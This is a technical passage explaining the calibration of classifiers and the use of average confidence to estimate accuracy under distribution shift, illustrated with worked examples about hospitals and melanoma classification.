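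In a bin with $n$ predictions at confidence $c$, a perfectly calibrated classifier's accuracy varies by chance around $c$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. The average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.8 times that. In the running example, with 300 predictions at 0.60, 300 at 0.80 and 400 at 0.95, the estimated ECE would average about 0.016, although the true value is zero. With 100 predictions in the same proportions, it would average about 0.05.

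*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes this overestimate and notes that it may differ between models, so it can also distort a comparison between two classifiers. It proposes subtracting an approximation of the bias, which it calls a heuristic. Berta and colleagues avoid the overestimate by learning the relation between stated and true probabilities on one part of the data and measuring the error on another, where a poorly learned relation can only lower the estimate.

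So the binned ECE can be too low because errors cancel within bins or too high because of noise. Both happened in the simulations of *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), where the number of bins that minimized the bias grew with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper bounds on the bias and used them to find an optimal number of bins. They did this for the two usual kinds of bins, those of equal width (as in the table) and those that each hold the same number of predictions.

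No choice of bins removes the difficulty completely. A network's confidences are continuous, so hardly any two photographs have exactly the same one. We therefore can't observe the accuracy at a single confidence level, and have to assume that nearby levels have similar accuracies. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites the result that, without assumptions, no estimator of the version of the ECE that squares the gaps is guaranteed to approach the true value as the sample grows.

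If only the overall accuracy matters, an easier check is average confidence minus accuracy on a labelled sample, which needs no bins and is an unbiased estimate of the true difference. The ECE and the diagram are still useful for detecting errors that cancel in that difference.

A classifier with a low ECE can also make rare but very confident errors. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a measure that sums $1/(1 - C)$ over the wrong predictions and divides by the number of all predictions. For a calibrated classifier, the result is close to 1. In the running example it is (120/0.40 + 60/0.20 + 20/0.05) / 1,000, which is exactly 1. One more error with a confidence of 0.9999 would raise it to about 11. Such an error may be disastrous for a patient, but it would barely change average confidence or the accuracy estimate based on it.

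### Temperature scaling

The usual correction divides all of a classifier's logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. For example, a classifier might assign a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |

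A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. As $T$ grows without limit, all three probabilities approach one third, and as $T$ approaches zero, the highest probability approaches 1. As with the doubled logits earlier, the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order.

Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood on the $n$ held-out labelled examples:

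$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability given to the true class at temperature $T$. The loss for one photograph is small when the true class has a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For the photograph above, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 increases the loss by 0.27 if the true class is the first one. It reduces the loss by 0.23 if the true class is the second and by 0.73 if it is the third. An overconfident classifier makes more errors than its confidences imply, so the savings outweigh the costs and the best temperature is above 1. With only one number to fit, the search takes a fraction of a second.

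On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5% before temperature scaling and 1.3% after it. The older LeNet went from 4.9% to 2.0%. Most of the other networks Guo and colleagues examined started between 4% and 10%.

More flexible corrections did not do better. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single number with a full matrix of coefficients, raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%. With 100 classes, the matrix has thousands of coefficients, so it overfitted the held-out images. Guo and colleagues concluded that a network's miscalibration is mostly an error in one overall scale.

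### How newer models compare

Hekler and colleagues tested six designs on ImageNet and found that the three newest, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. The lesson from the 2017 comparison between LeNet and the ResNet, that modern networks are overconfident, therefore does not hold for these newer image classifiers. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the earlier Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Because ConvNeXt was underconfident, its raw average confidence would have understated its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

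*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) also reports that ImageNet networks are mostly underconfident, including a ResNet-50. Hekler and colleagues' older models, which also included a ResNet-50, tended to be overconfident. So the direction of the error depends on how a network was trained as well as on its architecture.

Results on ImageNet do not carry over to medicine either. On four biomedical image datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, both older ones such as ResNet and newer ones such as ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections on these datasets, although more elaborate methods had beaten it on ImageNet.

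Models that state their confidence in words or numbers are a separate case. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports that most vision-language models of the time stated too much confidence, while OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated.

Temperature scaling can also overcorrect. In the 2024 paper, it made underconfident ImageNet networks slightly overconfident. The authors trace this to the loss, which favors a higher probability for the true class and so lowers the confidence of a wrong prediction only indirectly. They recast calibration as the yes-or-no question of whether the prediction is correct, and fit the correction to the confidence alone.

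This works best with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on the calibration set. Across the ConvNeXt models on ImageNet, the average ECE was 16.5% without correction, 3.7% with temperature scaling and 0.5% with histogram binning.

Histogram binning also makes the final step easy to follow. In the table of 200 photographs, every confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 becomes 0.85, every confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.75, and so on. Suppose the second hospital's unlabelled photographs fall into the five bins in equal shares. The raw average confidence would be about 0.75. The corrected estimate is

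$$\frac{0.60 + 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.85}{5} = 0.71$$

The estimate combines the first hospital's accuracy in each bin with the share of the second hospital's photographs that fall in that bin, and it uses no other information from those photographs.

### Setting average confidence equal to accuracy directly

At the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average logit of the true class equals the average of all the logits weighted by their probabilities. This follows from the derivative of the loss, which the 2024 paper gives. Minimising the loss doesn't make average confidence equal to accuracy, even on the calibration set.

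Suppose every photograph had logits 2, 1 and 0, and the true class were the first in 60% of cases, the second in 30% and the third in 10%. The average logit of the true class is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5. The average of the three logits, weighted by their softmax probabilities, equals 1.5 at a temperature of about 1.20, where the confidence is 0.616. Since the accuracy is 0.60, average confidence is 1.6 percentage points too high.

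Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the validation set:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\}$$

In the example, the solution is a temperature of about 1.28. Average confidence falls steadily as the temperature rises, so there is only one solution, and repeatedly halving an interval finds it. With $K$ classes, average confidence can't go below $1/K$, although the paper describes it as falling from 1 towards zero. A solution therefore exists only if the accuracy is above $1/K$, which any useful classifier achieves on balanced classes.

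The two methods gave similar results on image datasets. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave a temperature of 1.78 and reduced the ECE from 7.9% to 3.0%, while Clarté and colleagues' method gave 1.86 and reduced it to 2.5%. The largest error left by either method was for a VGG network on CIFAR-100, where the ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with temperature scaling and to 4.8% with theirs.

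That 4.8% arises because the method targets only the average. It guarantees mean calibration on the validation set but not calibration at individual confidence levels, as Clarté and colleagues acknowledge when they call the result calibrated "on average". In the earlier half-and-half example, average confidence already equals accuracy, so the method would leave the temperature at 1 and would not reduce the error of 10 percentage points at each level.

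The fitting forces the match on the validation set, as does histogram binning, so that match is also no evidence that the method worked. Only the check set can show whether the match holds on other photographs.

### The labels decide what the estimate means

All of these corrections fit the confidences to a particular set of labels. When experts disagree, the labels are often majority votes, and a classifier calibrated to those votes is overconfident about any one expert's answer.

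*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* demonstrates this on artificial data with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would give one label and 30% another, so the majority vote is always the first label. Temperature scaling on majority votes cut the ECE against those votes from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against a randomly drawn annotator's label from 6.3% to 9.6%.

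The same happens with human annotators. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each. Fitting a ResNet-50's temperature to the majority votes gave 2.03, with an ECE of 4.3% against a random annotator's label. Fitting it to the full distribution of labels gave 3.18 and reduced the ECE to 1.5%. One randomly chosen label per photograph worked almost exactly as well. A hospital that wants to know how often its classifier would agree with an individual pathologist therefore needs only one pathologist's label per photograph, rather than a majority vote.

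Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared a temperature fitted to single majority-vote labels with one fitted to the full distribution of human labels. The comparison covered nine combinations of model and data. Three used image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, and six used language models on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The temperature fitted to the distribution was higher in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, and it improved the Brier score against that distribution by 0.002 to 0.134. The average improvement was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language.

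The direction of this result is unsurprising, because Dogah gave the second temperature an advantage by fitting it to minimise the same Brier score on the other half of the test data. The sizes of the differences are more informative, but the largest come from a part of ChaosNLI where the models chose the right one of three answers only 50% to 53% of the time. The study is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 340 million parameters.

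Majority votes can also help with this. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), on judging the severity of cyberbullying, reports that temperature scaling without any label distributions closed half of the gap between the model's probabilities and the annotators' labels. A small correction fitted to the label distributions closed most of the rest.

Disagreement among experts differs from labelling error, where a correct answer exists and the label is wrong. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of the labels are swapped at random. A right prediction then matches its label 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% agrees with 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels. If the hospital calibrates to these labels, its estimate will be about 74%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that such noise generally biases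 the ECE with respect to the true label, and that neither a larger sample nor a majority vote generally removes the bias.

### The standard error of average confidence

Once the confidences are calibrated, averaging them over a sample gives an estimate with a smaller sampling error than counting correct answers on a labelled sample of the same size. In the running example, the average of $C^2$ is 0.3 × 0.60² + 0.3 × 0.80² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.661. Subtracting the square of the average confidence gives

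$$\text{Var}(C) = 0.661 - 0.80^2 = 0.021$$

If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160. When cases are independent, the standard error of an average is √(variance / sample size). With 1,000 cases, it is 0.0046 for average confidence and 0.0126 for the share of correct answers. The hospital would need about 7,600 labelled photographs to match the precision it gets from 1,000 unlabelled ones.

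The law of total variance explains the difference. It splits the variance of any quantity into the variance between groups and the average variance within them. With the groups formed by confidence, as in the proof,

$$\text{Var}\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y = \hat{Y}\}\big) = \text{Var}\big(a(C)\big) + E\big[a(C)(1 - a(C))\big]$$

Calibration lets us replace $a(C)$ with $C$:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y = \hat{Y}\}\big)}_{0.160} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(C)}_{0.021} + \underbrace{E\big[C(1 - C)\big]}_{0.139}$$

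The first term on the right reflects which photographs are in the sample, since some samples contain more easy cases than others. The second reflects whether each prediction then turns out to be right. A prediction with confidence 0.60 adds 0.60 to the sum of confidences but either 0 or 1 to the count of correct answers. Averaging the confidences removes this second source of randomness, as it did in Wilcox and de Figueiredo's comparison, where the true probabilities were known.

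The estimate is this precise only if the classifier is calibrated, and checking calibration requires labels. If the classifier is calibrated, the difference between average confidence and accuracy on a check set of $n$ labelled examples has variance $E[C(1-C)]/n$. With 1,000 labelled photographs, the standard error is 0.0118, so the check cannot reliably distinguish perfect calibration from a true gap of 2 percentage points.

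Suppose the hospital subtracts the gap found on its check set instead of assuming calibration. With 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled photographs from the same distribution, the two variances add up to (0.139 + 0.021) / 1,000. The standard error is again 0.0126, the same as the hospital would get by counting correct answers on the labelled photographs and ignoring the unlabelled ones. Millions of unlabelled photographs would reduce it only to 0.0118. On unchanged data, most of the apparent gain in precision therefore comes from assuming calibration.

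The standard error also doesn't measure bias. Suppose the uncorrected classifier from the table of 200 photographs, which has an average confidence of 0.82, has a true accuracy of 0.755. On 10,000 unlabelled photographs, the standard error would be about 0.0013, and the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.817 to 0.823. More photographs would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 0.755. For the classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.88, the standard error is zero whatever the accuracy.

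## Which changes in the data preserve the equality and which break it

The second hospital has no labels, so nobody can check the classifier's calibration there. Suppose the first hospital's correction made the classifier perfectly argmax-calibrated on the source distribution. Then average confidence at the second hospital equals accuracy there if predictions at each confidence level are right as often as they were at the first hospital.

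In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) write the probability that a prediction with a given confidence is correct as a function of both the classifier and the data distribution.

The published guarantees have the same limit. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* shows that average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimator of accuracy under certain general assumptions. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025) extends the approach to other performance measures for two-class problems and requires only calibrated confidences. But covariate shift typically makes calibration worse, according to Kivimäki's *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025).

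### The gap on the target

Let the subscripts S and T stand for source and target, so that $a_S(c)$ and $a_T(c)$ are the accuracies at confidence level $c$ on the two distributions. The formula for the error of the estimate still holds if we take every term on the target:

$$\text{AC}_T - \text{accuracy}_T = E_T[C - a_T(C)]$$

Adding and subtracting $a_S(C)$ splits this gap in two:

$$\text{AC}_T - \text{accuracy}_T = E_T[C - a_S(C)] + E_T[a_S(C) - a_T(C)]$$

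The first term is whatever miscalibration remained on the source, weighted by how often the target produces each confidence level. The second is the average drop in accuracy at fixed confidence. If the source was argmax-calibrated, the first term is zero and only the drop remains:

$$\text{AC}_T - \text{accuracy}_T = E_T[a_S(C) - a_T(C)]$$

This assumes that every confidence level on the target also occurred on the source. If the model's confidence never fell below 0.5 at the first hospital but often does at the second, $a_S$ is undefined at those levels. A fitted temperature still produces a number for such predictions, but no source data support it.

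The change in accuracy between the hospitals splits in a similar way:

$$\text{accuracy}_T - \text{accuracy}_S = \underbrace{E_T[a_S(C)] - E_S[a_S(C)]}_{\text{change in the mix of levels}} + \underbrace{E_T[a_T(C) - a_S(C)]}_{\text{change within levels}}$$

If the source is calibrated, the first part equals $\text{AC}_T - \text{AC}_S$. The change in average confidence therefore includes all of the accuracy change that comes from a different mix of confidence levels, and none of the accuracy change within levels.

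### When only the mix of confidence levels changes

Suppose a calibrated classifier uses two confidence levels, 0.6 and 0.9. At the first hospital, 20% of its predictions are at 0.6 and 80% are at 0.9. At the second hospital, the shares are reversed, but predictions at each level are right as often as before. Accuracy and average confidence both fall by 18 percentage points, as the first two rows of the table show. Average confidence can therefore still be a good estimate of accuracy after a large drop in accuracy.

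| Classifier | Share at 0.6 | Share at 0.9 | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax-calibrated | 20% | 80% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Argmax-calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Only mean-calibrated | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only mean-calibrated | 10% | 90% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Only mean-calibrated | 90% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The other rows are for the half-and-half classifier from earlier, which is right 70% of the time at confidence 0.6 and 80% of the time at 0.9. When each level has half the predictions, the two errors cancel. When 90% of the predictions are at 0.9, the overconfidence there adds 0.9 × 0.10 and the underconfidence at 0.6 subtracts 0.1 × 0.10, so the estimate is 8 points too high. Accuracy at each level hasn't changed, so the whole error comes from the first term of the gap, the miscalibration that was already there.

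A low ECE on the source doesn't rule this out. Suppose 99% of source predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 90% of the time, while the other 1% have confidence 0.6 and are right only 30% of the time. The source ECE is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. If every target prediction has confidence 0.6 and these are still right 30% of the time, average confidence overestimates accuracy by 30 points. The ECE gave the tightest bound on this error for a fixed distribution, but when the mix of confidence levels can change, the bound is the largest gap at any single level. That gap is also the hardest to measure, because it may occur at a level with very few labelled examples.

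Selecting inputs by their confidence is the one situation in which we know that only the mix has changed. If the first hospital's doctors take over every case with a confidence below 0.7, the cases at 0.9 are the same as before, and the average confidence of the remaining cases still equals their accuracy. If the doctors instead take over the cases that look difficult to them, the cases left at 0.9 may be easier than those they removed.

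### When the inputs change within a confidence level

Suppose that, of the first hospital's photographs with a confidence of 0.8, half are sharp and half are slightly blurred. The classifier is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones. Its accuracy at this confidence level is (0.95 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.80, so the classifier is calibrated at this level.

At the second hospital, 90% of the photographs at this level are blurred. Each kind of photograph is as hard as before, so this is a covariate shift. Accuracy is now 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.68, but the average confidence at this level is still 0.80, which is 12 points too high. If 90% were sharp instead, accuracy would be 0.92 and the average confidence would be 12 points too low.

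The confidences alone don't reveal this, because their histogram could be the same at both hospitals. Someone who looked at the photographs might notice the blur, but to recognize the problem they would also need to know that blur affects accuracy at a given confidence.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, work out exactly when a covariate shift leaves the accuracy at a confidence level unchanged. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the prediction on input $x$ is correct. Under covariate shift this is the same on source and target, because the input alone determines the predicted class and the probability of each label given the input has not changed. Their expectation consistency condition, in the version for argmax calibration, is

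$$a_S(c) = a_T(c) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E_S[m(X) \mid C = c] = E_T[m(X) \mid C = c]$$

The proof takes the law of total expectation once more. On either distribution, we can find the accuracy at level $c$ by taking the probability of a correct prediction for each input with that confidence and averaging over those inputs:

$$a(c) = P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c) = E\big[P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid X) \mid C = c\big] = E[m(X) \mid C = c]$$

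The middle step works because the confidence $C$ is a function of the input $X$, so $C$ adds no information once $X$ is known. The two sides of the condition therefore equal $a_S(c)$ and $a_T(c)$, so the condition holds exactly when $a_S(c) = a_T(c)$.

Dong and colleagues point out that for calibration under covariate shift, only the average of $m$ at each confidence level has to match between the source and target data. The inputs may otherwise differ by any amount. Many methods reweight the source data until its inputs match the target's, which is more than calibration requires.

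Their example has two classes and a single number $x$ as input. The source and target are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −0.5 and 0.5 respectively. The true probability of class 1 is $1 - 0.5|x|$, while the classifier gives it a probability of $1 - 0.25x^2$ (both formulas make sense only between −2 and 2, where most of the data lie). The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 at exactly two inputs, $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. On the source, $x = -1$ is 2.7 times as common as $x = 1$, and the ratio is reversed on the target. The true probability is 0.5 at both inputs, so predictions of class 1 with confidence 0.75 are right half the time on either distribution.

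The classifier in this example is badly overconfident, and the shift leaves it exactly as overconfident. The condition preserves the relation between confidence and accuracy, whether or not the two were equal to begin with. The example also depends on its symmetry. If the true probability were 0.6 at $x = -1$ and 0.4 at $x = 1$, these predictions would have an accuracy of about 0.55 on the source and 0.45 on the target.

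This condition is sufficient but not necessary for average confidence to equal overall accuracy, because a rise in accuracy at one confidence level can cancel a fall at another. Without labels, we can't verify that the condition holds or that the changes cancel.

Suppose the target contains no inputs that were impossible on the source. Then a classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy under every covariate shift if and only if its confidence equals $m(x)$ for practically every input, which is close to what Wilcox and de Figueiredo assumed in 1978. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose confidence is higher than $m(x)$ on a set of inputs that has positive probability on the source. Restricting the target to those inputs is a covariate shift, and it makes average confidence higher than accuracy. If confidence is instead lower than $m(x)$ on such a set, the same construction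 makes average confidence lower than accuracy. Argmax calibration alone therefore doesn't guarantee the equality under every covariate shift.

### Grouping loss

The variation in $m(x)$ among inputs with the same confidence has a name, the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a known decomposition of the expected Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\big[(C - a(C))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[(m(X) - a(C))^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[m(X)(1 - m(X))\big]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

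The irreducible loss remains even if the confidence is exactly right for every input, because the outcome is still uncertain. For the sharp and blurred photographs in equal shares, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the irreducible loss is 0.1375. The total is 0.16, the same as for a classifier with a confidence of 0.8 and an 80% chance of being right on each photograph. The two classifiers therefore have the same ECE and the same Brier score.

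Good accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss either. In a two-class problem, 0.65 and 0.95 are both above one half, so the predicted class is the more probable one for both kinds of photograph. No classifier could have higher expected accuracy, yet the confidence of 0.8 is wrong for every photograph. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a similar example and attribute the confusion to loose wording in the literature, including well-regarded works that describe calibrated confidences as the true probabilities.

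Grouping loss limits the damage that a covariate shift can do at a confidence level. Among inputs with confidence $c$, let $w(x)$ be the frequency of $x$ on the target divided by its frequency on the source. These ratios average 1 over the source inputs at that level, so

$$a_T(c) - a_S(c) = E_S[w(X)\,m(X) \mid C = c] - E_S[m(X) \mid C = c] = \text{Cov}_S\big(w(X),\, m(X) \mid C = c\big)$$

Accuracy at a level falls when the inputs that become more common are those on which the classifier is more often wrong, and it stays the same when the change in frequency has nothing to do with difficulty. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

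$$|a_T(c) - a_S(c)| \le \text{sd}_S(w \mid c) \times \text{sd}_S(m \mid c)$$

The second factor is the square root of the grouping loss at that level. In the example, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for blurred photographs and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for sharp ones, so its standard deviation is 0.8. The standard deviation of $m$ is 0.15. The product of the two standard deviations is 0.12, which equals the fall from 0.80 to 0.68.

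The grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration because nobody knows $m(x)$ for a single photograph. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They sort labelled examples into confidence bins and use half of the examples to train a decision tree, which divides each bin into regions according to the network's internal features. They then compare the regions' accuracies on the other half. If the predictions at confidence 0.7 fall into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that level is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It may be larger, because accuracy can also vary within each region. The method also subtracts the differences that would arise by chance in small regions.

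They applied it to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most networks had a substantial amount on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They corrected the confidences of one network, a ConvNeXt, with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. The corrected network was calibrated on these pictures as a whole but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. After looking at the pictures, they suggest that the regions differed in realism or in the kind of rendition.

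Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, BART. They trained it to judge whether a question belongs to a given topic, using five of the ten topics in a collection from Yahoo Answers. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those five topics, but did find it on the other five.

Recalibration doesn't remove the grouping loss, because the new confidence depends only on the old one. It can change 0.8 to 0.7, but it can't give different values to sharp and blurred photographs that both have a confidence of 0.8. Histogram binning increases the loss, since it merges different confidence levels. Suppose it merges the calibrated levels 0.6 and 0.9 into one bin at the first hospital, where 20% of predictions are at 0.6 and 80% are at 0.9. Every prediction then gets a confidence of 0.84. When the shares reverse, accuracy and the average original confidence both fall to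 0.66, but the binned confidence stays at 0.84.

The finding of little grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs does not rule out a large fall in accuracy at a given confidence level after a shift. Suppose only 1% of the source photographs at some level are blurred, and accuracy is again 0.65 on blurred photographs and 0.95 on the rest. The grouping loss is then about 0.0009, which an estimate could easily miss. If all the target photographs are blurred, accuracy at that level falls by almost 30 points. The bound still holds because blurred photographs have become 100 times as common, which makes its first factor large.

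### Inputs that the source never contained

Dong and colleagues define covariate shift without Garg and colleagues' requirement that target inputs be possible on the source. The difference matters when the second hospital's camera produces images that could not occur at the first. The probability of each diagnosis given such an image may well be the same regardless of hospital, in which case the shift satisfies the looser definition. But no amount of source data gives us $m(x)$ for these images, and the covariance formula does not apply, because computing $w(x)$ would require dividing by zero.

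Suppose 70% of the second hospital's photographs resemble those from the first, and the classifier is right on 88% of that 70%. The other 30% are of a new kind. Without further assumptions, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 61.6% (0.7 × 0.88), if every prediction on the new photographs is wrong, to 91.6%, if every one is right. Average confidence is still a single number, because the network also produces confidences for the new photographs.

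Such inputs cause some of the worst calibration failures. Dong and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.5% on the photographs and 55.8% on the sketches.

### When the classes change in frequency

A label shift can move average confidence in the opposite direction from accuracy. Suppose a classifier distinguishes melanomas from moles by a single feature, whether the lesion has an irregular border. In this example, 80% of melanomas and 10% of moles have an irregular border, and the first hospital sees equal numbers of melanomas and moles.

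Of the lesions there, 45% have an irregular border, and 0.40 / 0.45 = 88.9% of these are melanomas. Of the 55% without one, 0.45 / 0.55 = 81.8% are moles. A calibrated classifier predicts melanoma with confidence 0.889 in the first group and mole with confidence 0.818 in the second. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 0.85.

The second hospital is a referral centre where 90% of the lesions are melanomas. As before, 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions have an irregular border, so the share of all lesions with an irregular border is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%.

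| Prediction | Confidence | Share at first hospital | Share at second hospital | Accuracy at second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.889 | 45% | 73% | 0.986 |
| Mole | 0.818 | 55% | 27% | 0.333 |
| All | – | 100% | 100% | 0.810 |

Average confidence at the second hospital is 0.73 × 0.889 + 0.27 × 0.818 = 0.870. It has risen by 2 points because more predictions have the higher confidence. Accuracy has fallen by 4 points, to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. Melanoma predictions are now right more often than their confidence of 0.889, but only a third of mole predictions are right, because melanomas without an irregular border have become more common than moles.

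We can find out in general which classifiers have this problem. In a label shift, the inputs typical of each class stay the same. So both the average confidence on true members of a class and the share of them that the classifier gets right also stay the same. Call the difference between the two $g_y$ for class $y$:

$$g_y = E[C \mid Y = y] - P(\hat{Y} = y \mid Y = y)$$

Only the class frequencies change, so with $\pi_T(y)$ as the share of class $y$ on the target,

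$$\text{AC}_T - \text{accuracy}_T = \sum_y \pi_T(y)\, g_y$$

For melanomas, average confidence is 0.8 × 0.889 + 0.2 × 0.818 = 0.875 and the classifier gets 80% right, so $g$ is about +0.075. For moles, average confidence is 0.825 and the classifier gets 90% right, so $g$ is about −0.075. The two cancel when the classes are equally frequent. With 90% melanomas, average confidence is above accuracy by 0.8 × 0.075, or 6 points, and with 90% moles it is below accuracy by the same amount.

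So the equality holds under every label shift only if $g_y$ is zero for every class. Argmax calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it groups predictions by confidence and not by true class. The first hospital can use its labelled photographs to check whether $g_y$ is zero for each class. For melanoma, it would compare the classifier's average confidence on the true melanomas with the share of them that the classifier recognised.

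A symmetric problem passes this test. If 80% of melanomas and 20% of moles have an irregular border and the classes are equally common, the classifier's confidence is always 0.8. It gets 80% of each class right, so its accuracy stays at 80% even if the class frequencies change, and average confidence equals accuracy at both hospitals. Argmax calibration also holds, because every prediction has confidence 0.8 and 80% of predictions are right.

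The shift does break top-label calibration, which is a stricter property. When 90% of the cases are melanomas, predictions of melanoma are right 97% of the time and predictions of mole only 31% of the time. The second hospital could trust the estimate of overall accuracy and still be badly wrong about how often a prediction of mole is right.

The formula also covers an entirely new class. Suppose 5% of the second hospital's lesions belong to a class that is not among the classifier's labels. The classifier gets all of them wrong, with an average confidence of, say, 0.70. These lesions add 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 to average confidence and nothing to accuracy, so average confidence overestimates accuracy by 3.5 percentage points even if the classifier is calibrated on all the other lesions.

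### When the labels change and the inputs do not

In a pure concept shift, average confidence can't change, because confidence depends only on the input and the inputs keep the same frequencies. Accuracy can take any value from 0 to 100%, because the new labels could in principle match any fraction of the predictions.

In the earlier example, 60% of pathologists would write "melanoma" for every photograph. A classifier that always predicts melanoma with 100% confidence is calibrated at the first hospital, where the labels are majority votes. If each label at the second hospital comes from one randomly drawn pathologist, accuracy there is 60%, but average confidence is still 100%.

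If we know how many labels have changed, we can put an upper limit on the error. A new convention that changes the correct answer for 10% of the photographs can't change accuracy by more than 10 points, and the change is smaller if some of the new labels make wrong predictions right while others make right predictions wrong. So a hospital that knows its pathologists use "atypical mole" differently could limit its estimate of the error by checking how often this changes the label.

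### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that the failure under concept shift affects every method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data, not just average confidence. The result holds even if we know the source distribution $p_S(x, y)$ and the distribution of the target inputs $p_T(x)$ exactly, as if we had infinitely many examples. Their Proposition 1 states that, if the classifier can be any classifier, this information determines its target accuracy only when it also determines $p_T(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input on the target.

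One direction of the proof is simple, because we can calculate any classifier's accuracy if we know how often each input occurs in the target distribution and how probable each label is given that input.

For the other direction, suppose two versions of $p_T(y \mid x)$ both fit everything we know but differ on some inputs that occur on the target. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier whose accuracy depends on which version is true. With two classes, it predicts class 0 where the first version gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and class 1 where the first version gives it a lower one. For example, if the first version gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 on some input and the second gives it 0.4, the classifier predicts class 0, which is right 30% of the time under the first version and 60% under the second. The classifier does worse under the first version on every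 input where the two differ, so the differences can't cancel. The known data are the same in both cases, so any calculation from them gives the same accuracy estimate for both and must be wrong for at least one.

Someone who knew $p_T(y \mid x)$ could also construct the best possible classifier for the target. Garg and colleagues therefore say that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best predictor. This holds when the method has to work for any classifier, but for one particular classifier, two versions of the labels may happen to give the same accuracy.

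It follows (Corollary 1) that without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Each method relies on an assumption, stated or not, about what changed. Average confidence relies on accuracy at each confidence level staying the same, at least on average. Garg and colleagues say their own method must also fail on some shifts.

The melanoma example shows that the ambiguity can arise without unusual circumstances. At the second hospital, 73% of lesions have an irregular border, compared with 45% at the first. This difference has at least two ordinary explanations.

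| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
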